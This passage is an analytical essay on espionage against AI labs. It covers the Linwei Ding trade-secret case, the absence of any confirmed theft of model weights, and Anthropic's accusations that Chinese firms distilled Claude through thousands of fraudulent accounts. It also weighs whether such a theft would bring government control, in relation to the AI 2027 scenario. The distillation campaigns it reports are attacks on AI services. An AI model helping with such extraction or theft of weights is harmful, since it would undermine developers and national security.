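Gladstone AI's 2025 report on a national superintelligence project also found the labs badly exposed to espionage. It relied on interviews, and insiders can describe weaknesses that no company would publish. But readers can't check an unnamed person's account, and employees who are alarmed or have fallen out with a lab may be more willing to talk than those who think its security is good. The interviews are better evidence that people close to the labs were worried than of how often a spy would succeed. They also predate the changes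 of 2026.

### What the public record contains

As of early December 2026, no public source confirms that anyone has stolen the weights of a leading lab's closed model.

The best-documented theft from an AI developer involved research secrets. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, the files covered Google's own AI chips, its networking hardware, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. Prosecutors said that he was secretly working with two Chinese companies at the time and that he told investors he could build such a supercomputer by copying Google's. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports their allegation that, while he was in China promoting one of the companies, an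 intern used his badge to make him appear to be at the office.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. It was the Justice Department's first conviction for economic espionage involving AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets to benefit China* (2026). On 20 August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage convictions, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. The trade-secret convictions stood, and on 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a day less than a year in prison. Ding is appealing, and the State Department has sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former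 Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

The case is therefore poor evidence that the Chinese state steals from AI labs, but much better evidence that stealing from them is easy. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes a description of the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", yet Ding kept uploading files for about a year. Google was also not the easiest lab to steal from, if Dean is right that it protected its weights better than OpenAI and Anthropic did.

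The lack of a confirmed theft of model weights is only weak evidence that none has happened. Copying the weights leaves the original in place, so a lab may never notice. If it does notice, it may keep quiet to avoid alarming customers and investors, and its government may want secrecy to avoid revealing how it found out. The thief has even less reason to disclose the theft and can run the stolen model privately. Still, the lack of confirmed cases is slight evidence that such thefts are not frequent, since some would probably have become public by now.

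The labs are acting as if the threat is real. OpenAI has hired from the CIA and screened off parts of its offices, and Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies to watch for risks among its own staff, according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin 2026), which draws on Financial Times reporting. Anthropic told investors that people using false identities had applied for jobs there and that it expected more to do so. Constantin also mentions a bug in an OpenAI meeting room. Such security measures mostly protect secrets, which fits Dean's view that these are the easier target.

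### The distillation dispute

Public accusations of distillation are far more common than public reports of stolen weights, partly because a lab can see distillation happening when the questions arrive through its own service.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which would make each account look less unusual. Earlier that month, OpenAI had complained about DeepSeek in a letter to a House committee. It wrote that Chinese companies were getting around its access restrictions through third parties (quoted in Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*).

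In June, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of the largest campaign it had yet seen. By September it was accusing seven Chinese labs, and it attributed 151 million exchanges to a single Alibaba operation, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reported that the National Security Agency, the FBI and CISA (the US cybersecurity agency) issued a joint warning the same month and accused six companies.

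Alibaba did not respond when the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, asked for comment in June. The newspaper instead quoted Tian Feng, a former dean of the Intelligence Industry Research Institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who argued that the whole industry uses distillation and that Anthropic wants to "kick away the ladder" after climbing it (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). In September China responded more officially, warning of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models (Martindale, 2026, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*). Western critics add that the American labs trained their own models on other people's work without permission.

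Tian's reply does not address the fake accounts, which break Anthropic's terms whether or not distillation is normal. His point about motive is stronger, because Anthropic competes with these companies and would benefit from restrictions on them, and most of the detailed figures come from Anthropic. The agencies' warning supports the general charge. But EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* points out that neither the warning nor Anthropic's figures show how much distillation contributed to the Chinese models.

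### Is theft worth the trouble?

A state that wants a good model can download one whose weights are public. Edwards and Emberson of Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, found in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (May 2026) that the best such models were only about four months behind the best closed ones. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts China's best models about six and a half months behind America's, although the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power.

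If these figures are right, stealing a model already on sale would gain China about half a year. That is a modest return on an operation that might cost hundreds of millions of dollars and could work only once. The theft might still be tempting, but China would have a much weaker motive than it does in AI 2027.

Several things could strengthen the motive for theft. The lag is measured on models that outsiders can test, so a lab that keeps its best system in-house may be further ahead than the lag suggests, and outsiders cannot distil that system. The Chinese models may also be close partly because of distillation, in which case American labs could widen the gap by blocking it. A lead of a given length also matters more as AI speeds up research. Agent-2 triples the pace of OpenBrain's work on algorithms, so a four-month lead at that pace equals a year of ordinary progress.

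Open models may also become less open. Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* reports that Alibaba released the latest version of its main model without the weights, and that China's Ministry of Commerce has proposed limits on exporting AI that could attack critical infrastructure. "World-leading" language models could face restrictions too. China would still have its own models, but other states would lose an alternative to stealing. Russia, Gulf states and competing companies already spy on American AI firms, as China does, according to the New York Times investigation summarised in IANS's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026).

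The claim that theft is likely is therefore well supported for research secrets, which are small, widely known inside a lab and hard to protect, since staff can remember them and take them to a new employer. Large-scale copying of models' behaviour has very probably happened already. Weights could plausibly be stolen if a leading state made it a top priority, and there is no public evidence that any lab could withstand such an attempt. But the date of the theft in AI 2027 and the ease with which it succeeds are guesses. A state has most reason to try when a lab's model is much better than any that people can download or query, and by then the lab may have had time to restrict its connections.

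### Does a theft bring the government in?

There is much less evidence for the second claim. Dean expects the US government to learn of the theft within a month and to step in, partly because of the theft and partly because AI is becoming more powerful. He argues that a private company probably could not reach level 5 without substantial government help. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues likewise think that some of the strictest protections for secrets, such as isolated buildings, intensive vetting and limits on travel and remote work, might require government support and years of preparation. A lab that accepts government vetting gives officials some influence over who works there, even if they have no say in what it builds.

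So far, the US government has mostly acted against the suspected thieves. It prosecuted Ding, sanctioned his business network and publicly accused Chinese companies of distillation. None of this gave officials more control over Google, OpenAI or Anthropic. The government's strongest measures against a lab in 2026 were the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic and the export order on Fable 5, and neither followed a theft. IANS reports that the Trump administration disbanded a joint strike force of the Justice and Commerce Departments set up to fight technology theft. The labs, meanwhile, hired former intelligence officers as company employees.

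A recent scandal at Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, has so far followed the same course. Mint's *Behind the Nvidia affair sits a vast Chinese spying machine* reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lost his job in November after admitting an affair with a business associate whom US officials suspect of working with Chinese intelligence. The suspicion is unproven. Huang told Congress that he did not believe she was a spy, and China's Foreign Ministry called the allegation "purely unsubstantiated". Trump said the FBI was looking into the matter, and congressional committees called hearings. These consequences are serious for a company, but much less drastic than giving the government a seat in its management.

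All these cases are smaller than the theft in AI 2027, because the United States is not known in any of them to have lost a model that officials considered decisive. A confirmed theft of such a model would probably bring strict security rules very quickly, but probably nothing more. Even in AI 2027, the theft leads only to tighter security, and the Oversight Committee comes months later, after the leak about Agent-4.

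A theft can also make officials less willing to restrain a lab, as the theft of Agent-2 does in AI 2027. A president might then want tighter security at the lab but fewer limits on its work.

State ownership would not keep spies out either. Dean assumes that 0.5 per cent of key staff are compromised. That is roughly the rate he gives for the 1,000 most important people on the Manhattan Project, a secret programme run by the army, and it would mean about five spies among them.
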